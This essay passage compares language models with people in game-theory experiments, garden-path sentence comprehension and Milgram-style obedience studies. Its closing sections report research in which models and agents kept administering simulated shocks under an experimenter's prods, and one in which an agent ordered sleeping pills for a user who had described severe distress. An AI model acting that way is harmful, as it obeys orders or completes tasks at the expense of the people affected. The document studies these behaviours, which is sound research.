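Some of these figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for the first human estimate runs from 0 to 1.09, and the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same column runs from 0 to 4.23. But o1-preview clearly reasoned further ahead than people when p was two thirds, and with two players it played almost fully rationally.

The last column is the most informative, because changing p to 4/3 reverses the direction of the reasoning. The best choices now rise from 50 to 67 to 89 and reach 100 at the third step, so finding the equilibrium takes fewer steps than before. Yet every model except o1-preview chose as if at random, even though all of them had correctly answered questions about the rules and about the best reply to given numbers. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had learned mainly from versions in which the numbers go down. When they repeated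 the game for ten rounds and reported the average after each round, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the equilibrium, and they seemed to do so faster than people.

In the 11–20 money request game, designed by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets an extra $20. Asking for 20 guarantees $20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so each request shows how many steps of this reasoning the player took.

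No single request is an equilibrium, but a random mixture of requests is. In that mixture, every request a player might make must earn an average of 20, because asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 + 20 × P(20), where P(20) is the probability that the opponent asks for 20, so P(20) must be 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. People do not play this mixture. Kader and Lee estimate that most of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants thought two or three steps ahead, which means asking for 18 or 17. These two requests make up only 35% of the equilibrium mixture.

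Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched or exceeded people. The other five models showed little sign of thinking beyond the first step. Even o1-preview, the strongest model in the beauty contest, often asked for the safe 20 or seemed to choose at random. The models knew the best reply to any given request, but they seem to have misjudged what an opponent would ask for, or not to have taken it into account. Asking for 17 earns more on average than asking for 20 whenever more than 15% of opponents ask for 18, so the safe choice earns less against people. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gao and colleagues that also found models less sophisticated than people in this game.

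How deeply a model reasons in one game is a poor guide to how deeply it reasons in another. This is partly true of people too, but they thought further ahead in the money request game, where the steps are easy to see, than in the beauty contest, while o1-preview did the opposite.

Repeated games test whether a player can learn how an opponent behaves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs taken from an experiment on people. Rock beating scissors pays 4 to 0, any other win pays 3 to 1, and a tie gives both players 2. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, so a player who has only learned to choose evenly among the three will miss it. The result of one round influenced the next choice in half of the 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people, and the models applied such habits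 more rigidly than people did.

The researchers then matched people and six models against two simple programs. The first repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, played the move that would have beaten its own last one. Against it, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, and people won 2.0 more than they lost. The second program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against it, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost by 20 rounds. Both programs were completely predictable, so longer reasoning did not reliably help the models detect the opponent's pattern.

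These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Two projects test the same abilities more strictly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) has models play the beauty contest against recorded human choices, so a model wins by predicting what people chose rather than by choosing a number near 0. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) pits people and models against programs that reason a set number of steps ahead in rock-paper-scissors. It relabels the moves for the models, which may otherwise favour familiar names such as "rock", or the number 1 over 2 and 3.

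### A rational baseline with something missing?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a single explanation for these mismatches. A person's decision is the decision that the standard theory of the game prescribes, plus a correction δ. A model's decision is the theoretical one alone:

y(human) = y(theory) + δ
y(model) = y(theory)

According to Teo, δ exists because people cannot do the full calculation and use shortcuts instead. Models do not need to calculate in well-known games, because their training data includes textbooks and papers that contain the solutions. In unfamiliar games, models should make different errors from people. If this is right, better prompts cannot make a model a reliable substitute for people wherever δ is large, because a model told to act like a person only retrieves examples of human behaviour.

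The beauty contest provides the best evidence for the proposal. Models choose lower numbers than people when p is 2/3, probably the version most discussed in their training data, and nearly all of them fail at first when p is 4/3. We would expect this pattern if the models were retrieving a familiar solution, but it doesn't show that they were.

The dictator game is a serious problem for the account. In theory, a player who wants only money gives $0 out of $10. People give about $2.80 on average, and most models give $5, so the models are further from the theory than people are. If the baseline were an equal split instead, the models would fit, but people's correction would be −$2.20, and limited calculation would have to explain why people keep more for themselves. The dictator game requires no calculation, since a selfish player is obviously better off keeping $10 than $5. The responder's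 choice in the ultimatum game is just as simple, because people who refuse $2 know that it is more than nothing. Their refusals reflect what they want, and Fehr and Schmidt's α describes this without assuming any difficulty in reasoning.

Teo's evidence contains the same contradiction. Teo counts models as diverging from people in one consistent direction when they are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium, but in bargaining the equilibrium is selfish play, which lies on the opposite side of the human average from fair play. The definition of the theoretical decision can also change from game to game, which makes the account easier to fit to results and harder to refute. Teo's formula for fairness also has its sign reversed, since it adds a positive amount when the responder gets less than a fair share.

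The table of studies behind the proposal relies heavily on abstracts, and the full papers support it less well than the abstracts do. The table lists GPT-4 among the models in Aher and colleagues' replications, but they did not run the ultimatum game on it. It describes Kitadai and colleagues' finding as a move towards equilibrium, as they do, but omits the offers of 40 and 45, which show how small the move was. Teo's summary that models refuse fewer unfair offers than people does not fit GPT-3.5, which refused more in Zakazov and colleagues' experiment.

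Teo does say what would count against the account. A model's departures from theory would have to resemble human ones without any prompting to act like a person. They should vary with features of the situation, lean in a predictable direction, depend on earlier rounds and stay stable when the wording changes. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku have met the last condition in the dictator game, where they kept to an equal split across ten wordings that did not ask for fairness. That is only one of the four conditions, but the result is hard to reconcile with Teo's account, which expects a model's departures from selfish play to be close to zero. Teo also predicts that people depart from theory by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a named individual than when they face an anonymous group. No existing study has compared enough games under matched conditions to test that.

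Even in the beauty contest, where the account works best, a player may choose a high number because they expect others to, not because they failed to calculate. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had people play for real money, with a £3 prize in the three-player version, against other people and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the models, so the same people could reason their way to lower numbers when they expected their opponents to do so too. Part of what Teo counts as limited calculation is therefore a belief about the other players, which is often correct when those players are human.

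## Are models misled by the same sentences as people?

Misreading a sentence is more clearly a mistake than refusing free money or picking a high number in a beauty-contest game, which a player may have a good reason to do. Psychologists can cause misreadings with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one interpretation and then continue in a way that only another allows. A recurring example in this research is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods."

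In "While the man hunted the deer ran...", "hunted" can take an object but does not need one, so most readers first take "the deer" as the thing the man is hunting. They then reach "ran", the verb of the main clause, which needs a subject, and no noun is left. They have to detach "the deer" from "hunted" and make it the subject of "ran", a step called reanalysis. A comma after "hunted" would have made it clear from the start that the verb has no object.

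Readers slow down at "ran", and many never fully correct their first reading. In 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues asked people questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after sentences of this kind. People answered yes more often than after unambiguous versions, especially when the ambiguous part was longer ("the deer that was brown and graceful"). They understood that the deer ran, but still thought the man hunted it. A replication on a model can therefore test for both difficulty at "ran" and a misreading that remains after the sentence has ended.

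### Judging the grammar

Aher and colleagues had models simulate people judging whether sentences are grammatical, which tests neither effect directly. In each prompt, a named person, such as Ms. Olson, has to judge a sentence, and the model completes the record with "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". They used 1,000 names, 24 of Christianson's garden-path sentences, and 24 controls that differed only by a comma. The two smallest of the five GPT models tended to call every sentence ungrammatical, and the next two distinguished the garden-path sentences from the controls only weakly. The largest, text-davinci-002, was more likely to call the garden-path sentence ungrammatical than its control in all 24 pairs, and its results were the closest to those of humans.

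The researchers also wrote 24 new sentences, because the published ones were probably in the models' training data. One was "While the butler answered the door that was large and green blew shut." The new sentences closely follow the pattern of the originals, including the pair of adjectives, so a model could recognise the pattern without having been trained on the specific sentence.

Judgements of grammar are weaker evidence than answers to a comprehension question. Garden-path sentences are grammatical, so calling one ungrammatical suggests that the reader failed to repair the first reading, but it doesn't show what the reader thinks happened. A reader can call the deer sentence grammatical and still believe that the man hunted the deer, or understand it perfectly and object to the missing comma, which is the only difference between the sentence and its control. Aher and colleagues also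 compared the model's judgements of grammar with human rates of lasting misunderstanding, so the agreement between the two shows at most that the model and people both have trouble with garden-path sentences.

### Asking about the deer

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and models the same comprehension questions. They started from three possible reasons why people think the man hunted the deer, and changed the sentence to test each one:

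- The order of the words may mislead readers. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has the same meaning without the garden path.
- Deer are plausible things to hunt. In another version, a child runs into the woods instead.
- Hunting has to have a target. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" uses a verb that is complete without one, because the boy can wash himself.

This produced 228 sentences. Each came with a simple question ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and a critical one ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). Ten people answered each question, and every participant saw only one test sentence. People answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly but only 37.0% of the critical ones.

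All three reasons had some support. People did better when the clauses were in the easier order, when the object was implausible, and when the verb was one like "washed". Plausibility mattered more than word order. For sentences like the original deer example, the benefit of reordering the clauses was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% on the critical questions, and Google's Gemma 27B came second with 74%. The three changes had similar effects on many of the models as on people. All the models ranked the six combinations of order, plausibility and verb in roughly the same order of difficulty as people did. Larger models also agreed more with people about which individual sentences were hard, which is a more demanding test than ranking six averages.

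*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) extended the comparison to seven structures and 31 models. Four are garden paths, including the deer type, and the other three structures are hard for different reasons. "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" makes readers keep track of several unfinished clauses. "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" contains two similar nouns that are easy to confuse. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore every head injury, but readers usually take it to mean the opposite.

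People found both groups hard, scoring 25.8% on garden paths and 32.4% on the rest. GPT-5, at low thinking effort, scored 46.8% on garden paths and 93.7% on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of garden path. The plain versions avoid the ambiguity, for example by reordering the clauses or adding "that".

| Garden-path example | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, plain version | GPT-5, high effort |
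|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |

In the second example, "houses" is a verb, and the complex provides homes for married soldiers. In the last, someone else hired the chef.

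More thinking raised GPT-5's average on the four garden paths from 46.8% to 88.5%, but made almost no difference on the other structures, where it had little room to improve. OpenAI's o3 rose from 66.5% to about 79% on garden paths. Smaller models gained less reliably. With thinking mode on, Qwen 32B improved from 16% to 60% on sentences like the policeman example but stayed at 5% on sentences like the deer example, where Qwen 8B fell from 28% to 1%. Thinking doesn't help every model with these sentences, but a score without it can greatly understate what a model can do.

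### Is "yes" a misreading?

People and models took the test under different conditions. Participants saw one word at a time, each for half a second including a short blank, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence and question at once, after several examples with correct answers.

The time limit alone can't explain the human scores, since people answered nearly all the simple questions correctly under the same limit. They also scored only 13.3% on the deer type, where guessing would have given about 50%. But reanalysis depends on the earlier words, which people can reread under normal conditions. GPT-5's lead over people therefore isn't evidence that it would do better than someone who had the sentence on a page. Comparing garden-path and plain sentences within each group is safer, because each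 group read both kinds under the same conditions.

The scoring is a larger problem. The researchers counted "no" as the correct answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but as Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, the accurate answer is "not necessarily". The man was hunting something and a deer was running away, so a reader who parsed the sentence correctly might still reasonably conclude that he was hunting the deer.

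The plain version of the deer sentence, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", has no garden path, yet only 19.1% of people's answers to it were "correct", against 13.3% for the garden-path version. GPT-5 at low effort scored slightly lower on the plain version (27%) than on the garden-path version (32%). Most of the "yes" answers to the deer question therefore probably come from a sensible guess about the scene rather than a failure to parse the sentence. The policeman example has a similar weakness, since someone who saw that the lights were off presumably saw the lights.

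The other two types provide much better evidence that GPT-5 was misled. At low effort, it answered 98% of questions correctly when the sentence made clear that someone had hired the chef, and 65% when it did not. For sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers", it scored 80% on the plain versions and 45% on the garden-path versions. For both types, more thinking brought the garden-path score close to the plain one, as expected if thinking helps the model correct its first reading. But on the deer type, more thinking raised the garden-path score to 87%, far above the 27% for plain sentences at low effort. GPT-5 probably also became stricter about what the sentence implies, and yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish this from better parsing.

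Amouyal and colleagues also tested models without a yes-or-no question, by asking them to split each sentence in two. A correct answer for the deer example was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." An answer was wrong if the deer appeared in the same sentence as the hunting. Almost all the models got more than 90% of the reordered sentences right, and all did worse on the garden paths. The two versions differ only in the order of the clauses, so a sensible guess that the man hunted the deer would affect both and can't explain the gap. People make the same error when they paraphrase. In a 2009 experiment by Nikole Patson and colleagues, they often wrote that the boy washed the dog and the dog barked. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog from the garden-path version, but drew the scene correctly from the reordered one.

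### Measuring surprise at "ran"

Comprehension questions come after the sentence. To study difficulty while people are still reading, psychologists measure how long they spend on each word. Language models have no comparable reading time, so researchers use the probability that a model gives to each word. Surprisal theory, developed by John Hale and Roger Levy, holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal:

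surprisal = −log₂ p(word | previous words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. If the theory is right, readers slow down at "ran" because they did not expect it, and the slowdown needs no separate explanation.

To test this, researchers first use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then multiply that figure by the difference in surprisal between a garden-path sentence and its unambiguous control. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives an example using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and reading times from 2,000 people. In sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which means that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm, the ambiguity adds about 4 bits across "remained"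 and the next two words. At about 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is 8 milliseconds, but people slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds.

Models underestimate how much misleading sentences slow readers, possibly because sentence structure affects readers more than it affects models. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) trained models to predict each word's grammatical role as well as the word itself. They could then measure how surprising the structure was and give that its own weight when predicting reading times. The predicted slowdowns grew, but they were still only about a tenth of the size of the real ones.

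Timkey and colleagues tested another explanation, that models keep track of more interpretations at once than people can. If a model still gives the correct reading some probability, the words that confirm that reading will have lower surprisal. The researchers used models that build explicit grammatical analyses, and limited how many each could keep at once, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer usually increased the predicted slowdown, but not nearly enough to match people's. Even when they removed every correct analysis, the prediction remained far too small, because the models gave the next word too much probability under a reading that made it ungrammatical. The researchers suggest that people's reading times include time spent on a separate reanalysis step, which surprisal does not measure. Earlier eye-tracking work by the same group supports this, since surprisal could account for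 the slowdown when readers carried on but greatly underpredicted how often they went back to reread.

The failure may still lie in the models' probabilities rather than in the theory. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals matched human reading times on garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. Before the extra training, the smallest GPT-2 captured 7% to 19% of the human slowdown just after the word that resolves the ambiguity, depending on the type of sentence. Afterward, it captured 73% to 83%. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better, but predicted the text itself somewhat worse.

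The same method captured at most 22% of a different human slowdown, which researchers usually attribute to memory limits, so it could not make surprisal fit everything. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that if researchers can train a model on any data they like, it is hard to see what result could count against surprisal theory. Their model shows that a network can have roughly human levels of surprise at garden paths. It had to learn them from human reading times because learning to predict text had not produced them.

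Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier work finding that larger models tend to predict human reading times less well than smaller ones. In the comprehension tests, however, larger models matched people more closely in which sentences were hard. A larger model can therefore answer more like a person but be a worse measure of how hard people find each word.

### Do models fail to discard the first reading?

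Amouyal and colleagues suggest why strong models do so much better on other hard sentences than on garden paths. Nested clauses and similar nouns strain people's working memory, but a model can look back at every earlier word. Garden paths demand little memory but require readers to discard their first interpretation, and models may be no better at this than people are.

The contrast between 93.7% and 46.8% overstates the case for this, because the second figure includes the deer and policeman types, where a "wrong" answer may be reasonable. On the other two types, GPT-5 at low effort still averaged only 55%, against 89% for the plain versions, so there is still a difficulty to explain. Not every model shows the contrast. The instruction-tuned Llama 11B scored 65.7% on garden paths and 54.3% on the rest. However, it may simply have favoured "no", which is the correct answer to the garden-path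 questions. It scored only 33% on the head-injury type, where the correct answer is "yes".

A more direct test is to check whether a model still uses the first reading after the sentence has ruled it out. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, did this with open models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model read a garden-path sentence followed by the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured the log-odds, L, that the model would treat "the baby" as the object of "washed" rather than the start of a new clause. The first sentence came in four versions, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma. "Slept" cannot take an object, so the following comparison removes the separate effects of the verb and the missing comma:

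(L after "hunted the deer" − L after "slept the deer") − (L after "hunted, the deer" − L after "slept, the deer")

If the discarded reading had no further influence, the result should be about zero. Across 22 models it averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of treating "the baby" as an object. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man really hunted the deer.

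This is partly because a model computes its internal representation of each word from that word and the ones before it, and does not revise it when later words arrive. When the model reaches "ran", it has already represented "the deer" as something hunted, and later words can still draw on that representation. Ding replaced it with the one from the version with a comma, where the deer was never an object. This removed about 63% of the effect on average, and almost all of it in the two largest models. Replacing the representations of "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact.

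Corrected statements can have a similar effect outside grammar. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the withdrawn statement still shifted later predictions towards Thursday, compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner.

People also carry a discarded reading into the next sentence. In a 2006 experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, people completed fragments like "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% of the time after a version with a comma. When Ding copied this comparison directly, most of the Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, garden-path sentences lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 percentage points. The models had often copied the style of the first sentence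 and produced another garden-path sentence without a comma. The human participants spoke their completions aloud, so their answers had no punctuation. Once Ding excluded these continuations, all twelve models tested showed an effect in the same direction as people.

The models therefore keep the reading that they should discard, as the conjecture predicts, but it is less clear that this is why they answer "yes" to questions about the deer. In ten models that could answer the control questions correctly, Ding compared how much each of Christianson's sentences influenced later text with how often it produced a wrong "yes". Both measures were reliable, but their correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, so sentences that scored high on one did not tend to score high on the other.

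## Do models obey and disobey as Milgram's participants did?

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment takes a person through a long series of small steps, each slightly worse than the last, and records where they stop, whereas an ultimatum offer or a garden-path sentence calls for a single response.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) tested 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The participant saw the learner strapped into a chair, then sat in another room at a panel of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. He was told to give the learner a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, but the shocks were fake.

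The learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
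4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused, the session ended. If he gave in and balked again later, the experimenter started again from the first prod.

All 40 men gave the 300-volt shock. Five stopped there, nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Many sweated, trembled and objected while they obeyed. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the result, and on average they guessed that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts.

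No theory provides a normative answer for Milgram's experiment as game theory does for bargaining, but most people would say the participants should have stopped. A model that matches their behavior therefore reproduces what looks like a moral failure.

### What did the participants believe?

The participants' behaviour is only a failure if they thought the shocks were real. When Milgram asked them how painful the last shocks had been, they rated them 13.42 out of 14 on average, which suggests that they did. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) questions this, using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed that they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. An earlier study of 91 recorded interviews, described in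 PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), found that most obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not being harmed.

Participants who went up to 450 volts had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they never believed the shocks were real. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris also reanalysed Milgram's data. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they reply that participants overwhelmingly reported believing in the shocks, and that obedient and defiant participants reported similar levels of belief. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so distressed. Disbelief probably explains some of the obedience, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

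It is also unclear how closely the obedient participants followed orders. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins recounts how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy recoded recordings of 136 sessions. Participants who kept giving shocks often broke the rules of the memory test. Some read out questions while the learner was protesting, so he could not have heard them. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), the experimenter rarely corrected them.

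### A simulated laboratory

Aher and colleagues' simulation of the ultimatum game needed one prompt per decision. For Milgram's experiment, Aher and colleagues wrote a program that builds up a record of the session, using 100 names and the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002. It works as follows:

1. The program writes the opening scene, including Yale, the rigged draw, the switches and a short practice run.
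2. It adds a fixed description of the next stage, which gives the voltage and the learner's response.
3. It adds the participant's name, and the model continues the text. The program takes the first sentence as the participant's action.
4. The model classifies whether this action ends the experiment. If so, the session is over.
5. If not, the model classifies whether the participant gave the shock. If he disobeyed, the program adds the next prod and repeats the stage. Once all four prods have failed at one stage, the session ends.
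6. If he obeyed, the program moves to the next stage, until it reaches 450 volts.

The researchers added step 4 after a pilot in which the model kept writing that the participant had ended the experiment, while the program continued. The model then generated explanations for the contradiction, for example that the experiment had "restarted". The final version still produced some strange records. In one, Mr. Lopez ran out of the room in a panic at 405 volts, but the classifier did not count this as ending the session. At 420 volts, still outside, he could hear the learner's screams, although the script said that the learner was silent. He then refused every prod, and the session ended.

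In total, 75 of the 100 simulated participants reached 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. We can test whether these rates differ. Pooling the two groups gives a rate of 101/140, or 0.721. If both groups really had this rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.721 × 0.279 × (1/40 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.084.

The observed difference is 0.10, so z = 0.10/0.084 ≈ 1.19 and p ≈ 0.23. The rates are not significantly different, but this is weak evidence that they agree. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +27 percentage points. Any result from 47 to 80 out of 100 would have passed the same test, so a program that decided by coin toss whether each participant finished would have passed about three times in four. The calculation also treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 independent people.

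The 65% figure for humans is also only one of many. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. Obedience was 40% when the learner sat in the same room, according to another article in Scientific American, and almost everyone reached 450 volts when he gave no feedback. Reproducing these differences in a model would be much better evidence than matching a single rate.

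The timing of the refusals is more informative than the total. Of the 25 sessions that ended early, 23 ended after level 20, the 300-volt shock at which the learner starts pounding. All 14 of Milgram's defiant participants also stopped after giving that shock. So the simulated participants seem to respond to the learner's protest, although the model may have learned when to stop from accounts of the original experiment.

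To address this, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. Participants think they are studying which voices keep a sleepy driver awake. Whenever she drives dangerously, they press a button that briefly submerges her in water, which suffocates her but causes no permanent harm. After 20 submersions, she pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she makes no sound. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, and refusals rose sharply when she started honking and when she fell silent.

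This makes it unlikely that the model was just repeating memorised text about electric shocks. But the new scenario has the same structure and schedule of punishments, and a similarly insistent experimenter, so the model could still have recognised the plot. One simulated participant, Mr. Tran, "breaks character" and says he no longer wants to submerge the driver because it seems cruel, which suggests that the model had been treating the session as a performance.

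Obedience in these records may also occur simply because language models tend to continue repeated patterns. By 300 volts, the text contains many nearly identical sentences in which the participant gives a shock and moves on to the next question. Aher and colleagues found the disobedience more surprising than the obedience because it went against the instructions in the prompt.

### Later models as narrators

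Zakazov and colleagues also ran a version of the Milgram simulation. They called the participant "The Teacher" and ran each setup 50 times. They reported results for only three models because the others did not follow the setup. GPT-3.5 could not keep to the story, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified actions inconsistently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept apologising that it could not pretend. Excluding a model that refuses to take part can make models in general look more obedient than they are.

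DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pattern, rarely stopping before the learner started pounding. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped much earlier, which none of Milgram's participants did. All three models stopped far more often once the pounding began.

The models differed more clearly from people when the prompt gave the teacher a personality. In a human study by Laurent Bègue and colleagues, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks. Describing the teacher as highly agreeable had the opposite effect in all three models. The table shows the average stage at which sessions ended. The script appears to have 36 stages, because it includes some where the learner answers correctly, and the pounding begins at stage 27.

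| | Least agreeable | No personality | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

A person in this experiment can be agreeable towards the experimenter by obeying or towards the learner by stopping. In the human data, more agreeable people were more obedient. The models seem to have treated agreeableness as kindness to the learner, and the most agreeable teachers they played often apologised to him. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the trait acted as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. More conscientious people also gave stronger shocks in Bègue's study, but describing the teacher as conscientious had no significant effect on the models.

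These results can change between versions of the same model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote teachers who were less violent than those the May version wrote, and it responded more strongly to the instruction to be agreeable.

### Asking the model to press the button

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) came closer to prompting models directly. It gave 11 open models the teacher's role, so the models themselves had to obey or refuse instead of writing about a teacher who obeyed. Each answer had to begin with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". Fixed rules controlled the experimenter and the learner. The experiment used 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30, and the experimenter had five prods. Unlike Milgram's experimenter, he did not return to the first prod after each new refusal, so a model that kept objecting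 could end the session sooner.

The researchers ran 30 trials per model in each of eight conditions, 2,640 in all. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or about 20%. Three fairly small models accounted for 63 of the 65. In another condition, the program deleted the comments a model had added to its earlier choices, leaving only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE". This raised the total to 105. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model gave the final shock.

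| | Comments kept | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Other six models together (180 trials) | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3's rise from 0 to 18 is far too large to be chance. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that a model tends to continue the pattern of its recent actions, even when the stakes have changed. Deleting the model's comments leaves an unbroken run of presses for it to continue. It also removes any doubts the model had expressed, which might have given it a reason to stop, so the result does not show whether the unbroken run or the loss of those doubts matters more.

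Replacing the last prod with a threat to shut the model down left the total almost unchanged, at 61. When the program inserted "PRESSED" on every second turn as if the model had chosen it, the total rose to 101. This rise could also be evidence of pattern-following, but the insertions halved the model's opportunities to refuse.

The program's handling of refusals may have inflated some of these figures. The program discarded any answer in the wrong format and prompted the model again. In the condition closest to Milgram's, about 38% of gpt-oss-120B's answers and 40% of gpt-oss-20B's were invalid. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, though they have not checked. If they are right, a model that objected in its own words might press the button on the next attempt and be counted as obedient.

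DeepSeek-V3 was tested both as a narrator and as the teacher. When it narrated, its teachers continued to stage 33 of 36 on average. When it chose for itself, with its comments kept, it reached only the seventh of 12 buttons on average and never pressed the last. The two setups differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the kind of prompt, but a model's predictions about a teacher are clearly a poor guide to what it will choose in that role.

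In a July 2026 CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described a replication with agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions. His team built them on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open Chinese model Kimi. The agent continued to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. The agents rated higher voltages as less moral when the researchers later asked them to judge the shocks. Ben-Zion concludes that the models understood their actions were wrong and still obeyed.

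That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If an agent refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This makes the result more comparable with Milgram's, but it overrides some refusals that a model might give when acting as itself. An agent could also rank 450 volts as worse than 15 without believing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers did not tell the agents that the experiment was a simulation, but a model could guess this because the setup is famous.

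### A story, a role and an action

These experiments measure different things. When a model writes a story about a participant, the story shows what the model predicts such a person would do, or what it predicts would happen in that kind of story. Such predictions can be useful, since Milgram's students were badly wrong about what people would do.

When a model plays a role, its choices show how it responds to instructions and pressure within a described situation. *CoBRA* (2025) uses this approach to measure how much a simulated person defers to authority, turning Milgram's experiment into written scenarios and averaging the scores over 75 variations. But a model may press an imaginary button because it treats the scene as fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's apologies create the opposite problem, because refusing to play a role doesn't show that the model would refuse to hurt the learner.

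The third possibility is to let the model act through tools, which are commands that another program carries out, such as placing an order or changing a file. Ben-Zion describes another of his studies, in which an agent could buy things for a user. When the user first described severe distress and later asked for 20 packs of sleeping pills, the agent often placed the order. Such a test measures conduct more directly, because the model has to issue the command that would cause the harm. But the experimenter has to prevent any real harm, so the model may detect that the situation is a test, a doubt that Milgram's critics also raised about his participants.

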